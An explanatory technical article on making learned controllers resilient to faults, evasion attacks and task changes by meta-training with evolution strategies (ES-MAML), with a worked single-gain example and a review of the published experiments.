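# Adapting learned controllers to faults, attacks and task changes by meta-training with perturbed parameters

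## The problem and the method, step by step

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat contains a simple one, and a drone needs a better one to stay level in wind. A learned controller is a function, most often a neural network, whose parameters a training procedure adjusts until the machine scores well at its job. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of training by trial and reward, call such a function a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a table-tennis robot that tries different ways of hitting the ball, observes the score and gradually improves. One run from start to finish is called an episode, or rollout, and yields one score.

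Training mostly takes place in a simulator or on an undamaged machine. When a motor later wears out, someone tampers with the camera image, or the owner wants a different job done, the learned parameters no longer suit the situation. A designer can prepare for this by sampling many such disturbances during training, letting the controller adapt briefly to each, and judging it by its performance after adapting. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Most versions compute their parameter updates by backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation of derivatives used in nearly all neural-network training. Evolution strategies, a family of search methods modelled loosely on natural evolution, instead run copies of the controller with slightly altered parameters, compare their scores, and shift the parameters towards the copies that did better.

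### Faults, attacks and new goals

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, describes the control loop with three functions. The plant, meaning the physical system under control, moves from state x to the next state x' = f(x, u, w), where u is the command and w stands for outside influences such as gusts. Sensors produce a measurement y = h(x, v), where v is noise. The controller computes its command u = π(x̂, r) from an estimate x̂ of the state and a reference r, such as a target height. A disturbance changes one of these parts after training, and the right response depends on which part changed.

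A fault is a malfunction of a sensor, an actuator or the memory that holds the parameters. Bulusu lists motors that lose torque and valves that stick among the effects of ordinary wear. If such an actuator loses half its gain, a command u has the effect that u/2 used to have, so the controller has to send commands about twice as large. The function f has changed, but the measurements are still correct and the goal is the same. A broken sensor changes h instead, and damaged memory changes π itself.

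An evasion attack is a small, deliberate change to the inputs of a trained system, and it differs from noise in that somebody has chosen its direction. The standard one-step recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for image classifiers. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost of a network with parameters θ on input x with correct answer y. The attacker adds

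η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

so every pixel moves by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the cost. The reason such a small change can do harm is easiest to see in a linear function w·x. Its output shifts by ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|, a total that grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than ε.

A game-playing policy has no label for the correct action, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the action the policy rated highest as correct and computed the input change that pushed the policy away from it. Their policies played four Atari games using the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. Changing each value by at most 0.001 (ε = 0.001) cut the score by half or more in many cases. This is less than one brightness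 step in an 8-bit image, so a picture stored in that format would look exactly the same.

FGSM needs the network's parameters. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has them and black-box otherwise. For a black-box attack, Huang and colleagues trained a different policy for the same game, computed the input change on that policy, and applied it to the target. The attack did less harm when the attacker knew less about the target, but the harm remained large for most games. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant in which the attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the target and then makes a white-box attack on the surrogate.

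A search attack needs no substitute network. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, assumed that the attacker can only submit inputs and read the class probabilities. They submitted pairs of copies of an image, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and used the difference between the two outputs to estimate how to change the pixels. Then they took a small signed step, as in FGSM, and repeated the process. Against an image classifier, this forced a randomly chosen wrong label on 99.2% of 1,000 test images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label and no probability, the median rose to 2.7 million. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared three evolution strategies for this search, also on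 image classifiers. All three fooled the networks easily in most cases, but their success rates and query counts differed in harder set-ups. These results are not evidence about controllers, and the query counts make it doubtful that the attacks would transfer to them. An attacker can query the same photograph thousands of times, but a moving robot sees each observation only once, so the attacker would probably need a copy of the controller to practise on.

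The remaining kind of disturbance is a task change, where the machine and measurements are fine but the system should now do something else. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) gives a simple example, in which a point moves about a plane and should reach a goal somewhere in a unit square. The controller observes only the point's position, and the reward at each moment is minus the squared distance to the goal. The observation doesn't show when the goal has moved, so the controller can learn this only from the rewards.

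### A fixed controller or one that adapts

Designers have traditionally handled disturbances through robustness, which means choosing one fixed set of parameters that works tolerably well under every condition they can foresee. Classical control does this with safety margins, and learned control often does it by training on many randomly varied conditions at once (domain randomisation). A fixed controller has the advantage that it needs no trial runs after a disturbance and its behaviour does not change in the field.

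Bulusu observes that engineers can rarely anticipate all the conditions a system will meet in its lifetime, and that the common classical designs depend on an accurate model of the system being controlled. When a drone picks up a payload, its inertia changes and it needs new gains (the factors by which the controller multiplies its errors). If the firmware keeps the old gains, the drone becomes unstable. A fixed controller can also fail when the task changes. Finn and colleagues tested simulated robots that had to run either forward or backward, with the direction unknown at the start. No fixed set of parameters can do well at both when the observation does not reveal which direction is required. In some cases, training a single policy on all the tasks and then fine-tuning it worked worse than starting from random parameters.

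An adapting controller changes its parameters after the disturbance, and it needs trials to do so. Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes for each gradient step in most of their running tasks and 40 for the four-legged robot that had to go forward or backward. These episodes are easy to run in a simulator, but a damaged machine would have to complete 20 runs with the wrong parameters before the first correction. Much of the research therefore aims to shorten adaptation.

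### Training the starting point

Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the usual reference point. MAML keeps the learning rule fixed and trains the parameters from which learning starts. F_T(θ) is the expected score of a controller with parameters θ under disturbance T. MAML has two nested loops.

The inner loop is one ordinary gradient step, or a few, taken under one sampled disturbance:

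θ' = θ + α∇F_T(θ),

where α is the step size. (Finn and colleagues write it with losses and a minus sign, which comes to the same thing.) The general name for whatever turns θ into θ' is the adaptation operator, U(θ, T). The outer loop then looks for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E_T[F_T(U(θ, T))],

the average score after adaptation over disturbances that the designer samples from some distribution. The score of θ itself, before any adaptation, does not enter this objective. A start that performs badly everywhere is perfectly acceptable to MAML if one step repairs it, and this has consequences that the worked example below brings out.

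To improve θ by calculus one has to differentiate through the inner step. The chain rule gives, for each disturbance,

(I + α∇²F_T(θ)) · ∇F_T(θ').

The factor on the right is the gradient at the adapted parameters. The factor on the left describes how the adapted parameters change with the starting parameters. It contains the Hessian, ∇²F_T, a matrix of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. This is manageable for image classification, because software can multiply by the Hessian without writing it out, using an extra backward pass. When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives, accuracy on a standard image-recognition test with one example per class fell from 48.70% to 48.07%, a difference well within the error bars, and the network computation ran roughly a third faster.

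Controllers are harder to meta-train because the score comes from a physical or simulated world whose equations the algorithm does not have. Even first derivatives have to be estimated from sampled episodes, and Song, Gao and colleagues (2019) point out in *ES-MAML* that estimates of second derivatives can have extremely high variance. Reptile, a simpler related method from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, samples a task, trains on it for several steps, and moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the trained ones. Its inner loop still uses gradients, which evolution strategies also remove.

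### Updates from perturbed clones

An evolution strategy (ES) treats the controller and its world together as a black box: parameters go in, a score comes out. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, revived the approach for neural-network controllers. The score F(θ) may jump when θ changes slightly (a foot slips, the robot falls), and then it has no useful derivative. So the method works on a blurred version of it,

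F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σg)], with g drawn from N(0, I).

Here g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each parameter, and θ + σg is a perturbed clone. F_σ(θ) is the average score of all possible clones around θ. The perturbation scale σ sets how far the clones lie from θ, and choosing it well is a separate problem.

Unlike F, the blurred score always has a gradient, provided the scores stay within bounds, and one can get at it without differentiating F. The clones form a bell-shaped cloud centred on θ. If θ moves, the cloud moves with it, and clones on the side towards which it moves become more likely. The derivative of the log-probability of a clone with respect to the centre is g/σ, so

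∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σg) g] / σ.

In words: weight every direction of noise by the score it produced, and average. Since −g is as likely as g, one can replace g by −g in this formula and average the two versions. The result is the two-sided estimate,

∇F_σ(θ) = E[(F(θ + σg) − F(θ − σg)) g] / (2σ).

In practice, one draws a limited number of vectors g, runs the mirrored pair of clones for each, and averages the results. Both formulas have the same expected value, but the two-sided one is usually much less noisy. For example, adding 1,000 to every score would swamp an estimate from single clones with random error, but the 1,000 cancels when one clone's score is subtracted from the other's. Ilyas and colleagues used the same estimator to attack an image classifier, adding the noise to the pixels rather than to the parameters.

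The method learns only from each episode's total score, whereas policy-gradient methods, the common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, randomize the actions and learn from each individual step. Salimans and colleagues found ES moderately less data-efficient: on most Atari games, it needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match the final performance of A3C, then a leading algorithm. It used about two thirds less computation, partly because it doesn't need backpropagation. ES is better suited to long episodes because, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of a policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, while the corresponding term for ES does not depend on the episode's length.

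ES also parallelises very well. Computers that share their random seeds can reconstruct one another's noise vectors, so they only need to exchange scores. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. This parallelism reduces wall-clock time in simulation but doesn't help someone with a single physical robot.

In theory, the number of steps needed when searching in random directions grows in proportion to the number of parameters for general non-smooth problems, which can be a concern for networks with thousands of parameters. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the underlying problem matters more than the number of parameters, since a network with redundant parameters need not be any harder to improve.

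### The whole loop

Putting the clones into MAML's outer loop gives the complete procedure. Song and colleagues use one clone per sampled task. The form below uses a mirrored pair, consistent with their remark that practitioners usually prefer estimators that subtract a second score.

1. Sample a disturbance T (one motor at half strength, for instance) and a noise vector g.
2. Make two clones of the current starting parameters, θ + σg and θ − σg.
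3. Adapt each clone to T: run a few episodes under the disturbance and apply the operator U, which gives U(θ + σg, T) and U(θ − σg, T).
4. Run each adapted clone under T once more and record its score. Call the scores v₊ and v₋.
5. Update the starting parameters: θ ← θ + β(v₊ − v₋)g / (2σ), where β is the outer step size. Average over many pairs before each update, and return to step 1 until the scores stop improving.
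6. Deploy the controller with the final θ.
7. When a disturbance occurs in service, adapt again: apply the same U, starting from θ, with episodes on the real machine.

Steps 1 to 5 are the outer loop, or meta-training, and step 3 contains the inner loop. Step 5 only compares two scores after adaptation, so the method doesn't need the second derivatives that MAML uses to differentiate through the adaptation. It treats U as a black box, which can be a gradient step, a second round of perturbing and comparing with clones of the clone, or an update with no derivative.

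Most of the work is running episodes. If U uses K episodes and the final score takes one more, a pair of clones needs 2(K + 1) episodes, and an update that averages over n pairs needs 2n(K + 1). With K = 20 and n = 100, one update to θ takes 4,200 episodes. Step 7 takes only K. Nearly all the episodes happen before deployment, when they can be run in a simulator. The method depends on the simulated disturbances being like the ones that later occur.

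### One gain, worked through

A plant with a single number for its state shows every part of this. Let x be the distance from where the machine should be, and let

x' = x + bu, with u = −kx.

The number b measures how strongly the actuator acts, and the gain k is the controller's only parameter. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x' = (1 − bk)x, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. The score is −(1 − bk)², and its best possible value is 0. On a healthy plant b = 1, so k = 1 removes the error in one step.

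Now the actuator loses half its gain and b drops to 0.5. With k still at 1, half of the error survives each step, and the score falls from 0 to −0.25. Take σ = 0.2 and g = 1. The clones have gains 1.2 and 0.8. The first leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of the error and scores −0.16; the second leaves 0.6 and scores −0.36. The two-sided estimate is

(−0.16 − (−0.36)) · 1 / (2 · 0.2) = 0.5.

Differentiating the score also gives 2b(1 − bk) = 0.5. The agreement is exact because the score is quadratic in k and g was 1. A draw of g = 2 would have given 2.0 and a draw of g = 0.5 would have given 0.125, with an average of 0.5 over all draws, so an estimate from a single pair is unreliable even in this simple case. An estimate from a single clone is worse. The clone at 1.2 alone gives −0.16/0.2 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign, and the clone at 0.8 alone gives +1.8.

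An inner step of size 0.5 moves the gain from 1 to 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.25 and improves the score from −0.25 to about −0.14. The ideal gain for the damaged plant is 2, and each further step closes a quarter of the remaining distance. So far this is plain adaptation, starting from a gain that was trained for the healthy plant without any preparation for the fault.

### Absorption against recovery

To prepare the controller, let b be 1 (healthy) or 0.5 (damaged) with equal probability. The best fixed gain for both cases minimises (1 − k)² + (1 − 0.5k)², which gives k = 1.2. The healthy plant then scores −0.04 and the damaged one −0.16.

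Next, the controller takes one exact gradient step of size 0.5 after it is applied to the plant. This multiplies the remaining error share, 1 − bk, by 1 − b². For the healthy plant that factor is zero, so one step reaches the ideal gain from any starting point. For the damaged plant the factor is 0.75. The weak actuator makes the score less sensitive to the gain, so the gradient is smaller and the step falls short of the ideal gain.

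The outer loop therefore changes the starting gain only when the sampled plant is the damaged one. At k = 1, the same two clones have gains of 1.2 and 0.8. On the healthy plant, both adapt to a gain of exactly 1 and score 0, so the starting gain doesn't change. On the damaged plant, they adapt to 1.4 and 1.1 and score −0.09 and −0.2025, which gives an update direction of +0.28. (MAML's formula gives the same number, with the second derivative supplying the factor 0.75.) These updates raise the starting gain until it reaches 2, where the score after adaptation is perfect on both plants.

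| Starting gain | Healthy, before adapting | Damaged, before adapting | Healthy, after one step | Damaged, after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for the healthy plant) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 1.2 (best fixed gain) | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 2 (best start for one step) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column of the bottom row shows a drawback, which is that the healthy machine doesn't settle before the adaptation step. With b = 1 and k = 2, the plant obeys x' = −x, so an error of 1 becomes −1, then 1 again, and keeps alternating until the machine adapts. Any gain above 2 would make the swings grow. Meta-training puts the healthy plant at the edge of instability because it is the plant that one adaptation step can repair completely.

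*Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) adopts from a 2012 report of the US National Academy of Sciences a sequence of stages in which a system prepares for a disturbance, absorbs it, recovers, and then adapts to cope better with future ones. For a controller, absorption is its performance under a disturbance before any adaptation, and recovery is the regaining of performance through adaptation. (In control, "adaptation" means the adjustment that brings about the recovery, which is narrower than the paper's use.) The table also gives performance before and after adaptation for the healthy plant, since the controller has to cope with that too. Averaged over both plants, the start at 2 scores −0.5 before adaptation, against −0.1 for the fixed gain of 1.2. The start at 2 does very well on the damaged plant but poorly on the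 healthy one, and most machines spend most of their time in a healthy condition.

Something similar happens in a full-sized network, though on a curve-fitting problem rather than in control. Nichol and colleagues trained networks to fit sine waves of random height and phase from ten sample points. The waves average to zero over all phases, so ordinary training on the whole collection can do no better than a flat line at zero. Networks trained with MAML and Reptile also produced roughly that flat line before adaptation, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points they matched the particular wave closely, even away from the points. Their whole advantage therefore lay in how they responded to further training.

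The conflict in the one-gain example is not inevitable, and it can be reduced in several ways. The most direct is to count the score before adaptation as well as the score after it. If the two carry equal weight, the best starting gain is about 1.28. The healthy plant then scores −0.08 before any adaptation, and the damaged one reaches −0.07 after its step. Moskalenko and colleagues describe a similar compromise from the engineering literature, a weighted sum of performance under normal conditions and an overall indicator of resilience. The designer has to set the weight, knowing how often faults occur and how much harm a few seconds of poor control would do.

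The result also depends on the choice of algorithm. Nichol and colleagues note that Reptile with a single inner step amounts to ordinary training on the average score, and on this plant it settles at 1.2, the best fixed gain. With many inner steps it settles at 1.5, halfway between the ideal gains of 1 and 2, which fits their informal argument that Reptile converges toward a point close to the solutions of all the tasks.

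The benefit of this preparation also depends on where adaptation starts in service. A controller deployed at k = 2 on a healthy machine will adapt to k = 1 and stop swinging. If a fault arrives later and the controller continues from there, one step takes it only to 1.25, and the preparation has not helped. The controller has to return to the stored starting gain of 2, which requires a person or a system to detect that the plant has changed.

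Finally, the trade-off depends on how many inner steps are available for adaptation. With five steps instead of one, starting at a gain of 1.2 brings the damaged plant to a score of about −0.01. Starting at a gain of 2 still scores better, but the improvement hardly justifies an oscillating machine.

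## ES-MAML: meta-training without second derivatives

In 2019, Song and colleagues at Google Brain, Columbia University and UC Berkeley gave the name ES-MAML to the loop of perturbing, adapting and then scoring. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies* (2018) had already used an evolution strategy in the outer loop, but its inner loop used standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that compute gradients, such as PPO and DDPG. ES-MAML uses no backpropagation in either loop, and its inner loop can be almost any procedure that turns one set of parameters into another.

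### Why random actions make second derivatives hard to estimate

Policy-gradient methods need a stochastic policy, meaning a controller that draws its actions at random. Let P(τ|θ) be the probability that a controller with parameters θ produces the episode τ, and R(τ) the score of that episode. The gradient of the expected score F is then

∇F(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ|θ)].

The parameters enter this formula twice. They appear inside the brackets, and they also decide which episodes occur and so what the average runs over. A second differentiation therefore gives two terms:

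∇²F(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇²log P(τ|θ)] + E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ|θ) ∇log P(τ|θ)ᵀ].

Unless the programmer takes special care, automatic differentiation software treats the batch of recorded episodes as fixed and returns only the first term. Several later papers pointed out that the original MAML code had an error of this kind in its reinforcement-learning experiments. As a result, training did not account for how behaviour before adaptation contributes to the score afterwards, for example by gathering useful information in the first few episodes.

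A controller with a single parameter shows how much the missing term matters. Suppose it takes one action a per episode, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and its score is −a². The expected score is −θ² − 1, so the true second derivative is −2 everywhere. The first term alone averages θ² + 1, which is +2 at θ = 1 and has the wrong sign. Both terms together are right on average, but at θ = 1 an estimate from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 12. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 3,400 episodes. A real episode might have 200 steps. ∇log P is then a sum of 200 random vectors, and the second term multiplies that sum by itself.

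Two variants of MAML try to improve the estimate. ProMP accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, and T-MAML subtracts correction terms that average to zero. Song and colleagues considered both methods complicated and the variance still a problem. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) trained policy-gradient MAML on navigation tasks and found that estimating the second derivatives still required a batch of episodes orders of magnitude larger than estimating the gradients did.

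Leaving out the second derivatives does little harm in image classification. But Beikmohammadi and colleagues proved that when the sampled environments differ in curvature, training without them can settle at a point where the true gradient of the score after adaptation is not zero. The remaining gradient is proportional to the inner step size α, so a smaller α reduces the error but also limits how far the controller can adapt. In their gridworld tests, training without second derivatives levelled off below the exact method.

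### Adapting inside the black box

ES-MAML avoids the problem by placing the adaptation operator U inside the black box. The single-clone estimator then becomes

∇J_σ(θ) = E[F_T(U(θ + σg, T)) g] / σ,

where the average runs over disturbances T as well as noise vectors g. The information that the second derivative of F would have supplied is still there, in the scores. In the one-gain example, two clones started with gains 0.4 apart and ended 0.3 apart after adapting to the damaged plant. That ratio is the factor of 0.75 that MAML obtains by calculus.

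The noise has to come before the adaptation for this to work. Song and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which they blurred the score F first and then applied MAML's chain-rule formula to the blurred version. The second derivatives come back in that case, although clones can estimate them too, without backpropagation:

∇²F_σ(θ) = (E[F(θ + σh) hhᵀ] − F_σ(θ) I) / σ²,

with h a second noise vector. This estimate turned out to be very noisy. When the simulated four-legged robot Ant had to learn to run forward or backward, training went faster with the second-derivative term left out than with it included. On an exploration task the term helped slightly, but the error bars were large. The version without the term was also slightly faster than ES-MAML on the Ant, measured in episodes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it did badly with only five adaptation episodes and failed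 to reach similar scores even after many more training episodes.

ES-MAML's gradient estimate is biased because the inner loop adapts the controller from only a few episodes. This makes the adaptation noisy, and the average score of noisily adapted controllers differs from the score of the ideally adapted one. The bias seems harmless here because a machine in service will also adapt from a few episodes. For that noisy procedure, the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the score averaged over parameter perturbations.

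### The choice of adaptation operator

The standard operator is one ES gradient step. K perturbed copies of the clone θ + σg each run for one episode under the disturbance, and the clone then takes a step, scaled by α, along the gradient estimated from their scores. Song and colleagues used a perturbation scale of 0.1 in both loops, with step sizes of 0.05 for the inner loop and 0.01 for the outer.

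Hill climbing is simpler still. It perturbs the best parameters found so far, runs each candidate, keeps the winner if it beats the current best, and repeats this for several rounds. The ideal that it approximates is

U(θ, T) = the θ' with the highest F_T(θ') among all θ' within distance R of θ.

The hill-climbing operator has no useful derivative. If two candidates score almost the same, a tiny change in θ can reverse their order, and the adapted parameters jump from one to the other. MAML cannot differentiate through such a jump. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes MAML as suitable for any problem whose loss is smooth enough to compute gradients, and hill climbing does not meet that condition. ES-MAML needs only the final score, and averaging over many clones smooths out the jumps.

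Hill climbing also never returns parameters that scored worse than the ones it started from, whereas a gradient step estimated from a few episodes can. This guarantee depends on repeatable scores. On a real robot, a mediocre candidate can be selected because of one lucky episode. Batch hill climbing, a later variant for a walking robot, handles noisy scores.

The other operators refine the gradient step. DPP-ES picks perturbations that differ from one another as much as possible, so that K episodes explore a wider range of parameters. ASEBO restricts the search to a few promising directions. On HalfCheetah, ASEBO needed fewer training iterations than the standard step, but each iteration took so much extra computation that it was slower in real time. RBO, a regression-based operator, was expected to be robust to corrupted scores. Song and colleagues tested this by adding enormous errors to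 a quarter of the adaptation queries on Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that propels itself through a fluid, and found that RBO did no better than the standard step.

### What one outer update costs

With one clone per sampled disturbance instead of a mirrored pair, an update with n clones costs n(K + 1) episodes.

The published settings are more expensive than this suggests. Song and colleagues used 300 parallel workers, of which 150 evaluated perturbed clones and 150 evaluated the current parameters, whose score the estimator subtracts to reduce the noise. Each worker adapted to every task in the batch. If the current parameters go through adaptation like the clones, one outer update costs the following numbers of episodes:

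| Adaptation episodes K | One task | Two tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 6,600 | 16,500 |
| 20 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 31,500 |

The usual setting was K = 20 with episodes of 200 steps. With two tasks, running forward and running backward, a single update took 12,600 episodes, or about 2.5 million simulated time steps. The trained controller then adapted to one task in 20 episodes, or 4,000 steps. The workers can run on ordinary processors.

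Reducing K, the number of adaptation episodes, from 20 to 5 cuts the computation for an outer update by a factor of about 3.5 and shortens the time a disturbed machine spends on trial runs, but each adaptation is based on only five scores.

### Searching for a hidden goal

ES-MAML's clearest successes came on tasks where the controller has to search. In the four-corners task, a point moves on a square and earns reward for approaching one chosen corner, but only once it is close. Other researchers had designed the task to expose poor exploration in policy-gradient MAML. With K = 20, ES-MAML found the right corner using its standard operator, whereas policy-gradient MAML needed changes that encourage exploration.

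The policy-gradient method uses a stochastic policy, which varies its actions randomly at every step. ES-MAML instead perturbs the parameters, and each perturbed copy keeps the same parameters, and hence the same tendency, throughout the episode. ES-MAML learned starting parameters whose 20 perturbed copies set off in different directions, so together they could scan the square. The same pattern appeared on an easier navigation task with reward everywhere, where the policy-gradient controller made many tiny movements and triangulated the goal from the differences in reward.

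Performance on the four corners task fell when K dropped to 10 or 5, and both DPP-ES and hill climbing recovered some of the loss. *Closing the Sim-To-Real Gap with Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, a talk by Song, Yang and colleagues on the later robot work, ranks hill climbing first of the three operators. They also tested a version of the task with a penalty of 100 million for going to a wrong corner. The standard step and DPP-ES did much worse on it, while hill climbing still worked. A single huge negative score dominates a weighted average and can badly distort the gradient step, but hill climbing discards the candidate that received it.

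### The comparison with policy gradients

Song and colleagues ran the main comparison on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant and the two-legged Walker2d. In one set of tasks, the robot had to run either forward or backward, and in the other it had to reach an unknown target speed. With K = 5 episodes of 200 steps each, ES-MAML's inner loop receives five numbers, while policy-gradient MAML can use 1,000 state-action pairs, so one might expect having few episodes to hurt ES-MAML most.

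ES-MAML did as well as or better than policy-gradient MAML on forward and backward running, but policy-gradient MAML was generally better at matching a target speed. This is probably because five total scores are enough to tell two directions apart, but rewards at individual steps give much more information about how far the robot is from the right speed. With few adaptation episodes, policy-gradient MAML was erratic, and some of its runs failed completely. On a real machine, this unreliability could matter more than a somewhat higher average score.

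Some caution is warranted because these results are mostly learning curves from three random seeds per method, and the policy-gradient runs used default settings from an earlier paper, which may not have suited them. Song and colleagues also removed the control costs and the survival bonus from the Ant's reward, because a robot that stands still can collect the bonus and appear to make progress. This makes the test cleaner, but the scores aren't comparable with those in earlier papers.

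ES-MAML was at a clear disadvantage on fitting sine waves, a supervised problem with no controller, because estimating gradients from clones is inefficient when exact gradients are available. Song and colleagues computed the inner step by ordinary backpropagation and used clones only in the outer loop. ES-MAML approached the squared error of about 0.5 that MAML had reached after one step on five points, but it took surprisingly many training iterations for such a simple problem.

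### Deterministic and linear controllers

Because ES-MAML puts the randomness in the parameters, it can train a deterministic policy, which always gives the same command for the same observation. Policy-gradient methods can make their actions less random, but they then explore less. The difference matters most on a machine that falls over easily. When balancing a pole on a cart with a biased sensor, ES-MAML stably held the maximum score of 500. It was also steadier than policy gradients on the Swimmer and Walker2d robots, where policy gradients were already known to be unstable.

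Deterministic policies can still be unsafe, because each perturbed copy is a slightly wrong controller that runs for a whole episode, and some copies may fall. However, deterministic policies avoid the additional jerks that random commands would cause.

Many of the controllers were also linear, with each command a weighted sum of the measurements. A robot with 17 measurements and 6 motors then needs 102 weights. Adding a hidden layer of 32 units, the width Song and colleagues used, raises the number to 736, not counting constant offsets. Linear controllers trained faster than networks on the running tasks, and on Swimmer and Walker2d they beat networks with one or two hidden layers. Earlier work on policy-gradient MAML had instead found that deeper networks help. Fewer weights mean fewer directions to search, so the outer loop can use fewer clones. This advantage may not extend to controllers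 that use camera images, where a weighted sum of pixels is unlikely to be enough.

### The disturbances that were left out

Nearly all the disturbances in the 2019 experiments were task changes: a different corner, direction or speed. The only fault was a biased sensor on the cart. Song and colleagues did not break motors, damage the stored parameters or make evasion attacks on the observations. The corrupted queries on Swimmer were the closest to an attack, but the errors were random and affected the scores used for adaptation, not the controller's observations. The experiments therefore show that ES-MAML can adapt quickly to a new goal, but provide little evidence of how it copes with a damaged machine.

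### Later tests and extensions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined the parts of the method separately. Researchers have made evolution strategies practical for much larger networks than those in ES-MAML, which had at most thousands of weights in the running tasks. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), early implementations were limited to millions of parameters, while recent ones compete with policy-gradient training for fine-tuning language models. Hardware is part of the obstacle. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that a separate, unstructured noise matrix for every clone uses graphics processors inefficiently, and they replace it with low-rank noise, which takes far fewer numbers to describe. These advances reduce the computation needed to run clones of a large network, but not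 the number of episodes a physical machine needs to adapt.

MAML still has trouble with repeated gradient steps. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tested it on four robot-arm tasks not used in training, with one to three adaptation steps. On opening a drawer and placing an object on a shelf, the first step helped a lot, but later steps added little or did harm. Performance on closing a door improved with every step, while performance on pulling a lever was barely better than an untrained controller's. Hill climbing would reject the harmful steps if scores were repeatable, but the test did not include it.

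*Model-Agnostic Meta-Policy Optimization via Zeroth-Order Estimation* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2025) is the closest theoretical successor. Its method perturbs, adapts and scores in the same order, but for linear plants with quadratic costs, a standard model in control theory, and it draws perturbations from a sphere of fixed radius. The analysis assumes that training begins from a controller that is stable on every plant in the collection, with small enough steps and enough sufficiently long episodes. Under these conditions, with high probability, every later starting controller is also stable, both before and after adaptation. Training also converges to a nearly optimal starting point. The stability condition would exclude the gain of 2 in the one-gain example, because that gain left the healthy plant swinging forever.

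Some collections of plants have no such starting point. Pan and colleagues give an example with two plants of the form x' = ax + bu, where u = −kx. The plant with a = 3 and b = 4 is stable only for gains between 0.5 and 1, and the plant with a = 1 and b = −1 only for gains between −2 and 0. No single gain stabilises both, so one shared starting point may not be enough when faults can reverse an actuator's effect.

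The numerical test used only five randomly generated plants, with at most 20 state variables and 10 commands. Each loop used 100 perturbations, for a total of 50,500 simulated episodes per update across all five plants. The average cost approached that of controllers tuned to each plant separately. But the plotted cost is for the starting controller before it adapts, so the test supports the claim that training converges but gives little evidence of successful adaptation.

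ES-MAML had already been tested on changes in the dynamics of a full robot in 2020. Song and colleagues remark in their talk that earlier MAML experiments had changed the reward rather than the physics, although changes in physics matter more for walking in the real world. They went on to train ES-MAML on a simulated four-legged robot with varying mass, battery voltage, foot friction and motor strength, then tried it on the physical robot.

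## How large the parameter perturbations should be

Song and colleagues set the perturbation scale σ to 0.1 for their small controllers, while Salimans and colleagues used 0.02 for a humanoid network with far more weights. These values are hard to compare directly because a clone's typical distance from its parent is about σ times the square root of the number of parameters. That distance is about 1 for 102 weights at σ = 0.1 and about 8 for 167,000 weights at σ = 0.02. The choice of σ affects how many episodes training needs and which parameters it finds.

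### Three different sizes

The σ of meta-training applies to clones that run in a simulator, so one that crashes costs only computing time.

Run-time search, which runs its trials on the real machine, also has a step size. In hill climbing, this is the size of the change the machine tries after a disturbance. An ES gradient step has both a perturbation scale and a factor α for the move that follows. The oldest rule for adjusting the step size, described by Majid and colleagues, applies to a search that compares one parent with one perturbed copy at a time. The step grows if more than a fifth of the copies beat their parent and shrinks if fewer do. CMA-ES, a popular later strategy, compares the path of its recent steps with the length expected under random selection, and takes larger steps when the path is longer. Such rules need a record of trials. With 20 adaptation episodes and a check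 after every ten, the step size can change only once before the trials run out.

Disturbance magnitude measures the fault, attack or task change itself, such as the share of damaged weights or the size of an input change. It is easily confused with σ when a memory fault damages the stored parameters, since both then describe changes to the weights. But adding noise of 0.02 to every weight is very different from setting a tenth of the weights to zero. Papers do not always report both numbers, and one study that trains for faults, evasion attacks and task changes together does not report σ.

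### Noise against blur

Suppose each score carries a random error with standard deviation s, perhaps because the floor is uneven. In the one-gain example with g = ±1, the two-sided estimate divides the difference between two scores by 2σ. The difference has an error of √2·s, so the noise in the estimate is

√2·s / (2σ) = s / (√2·σ).

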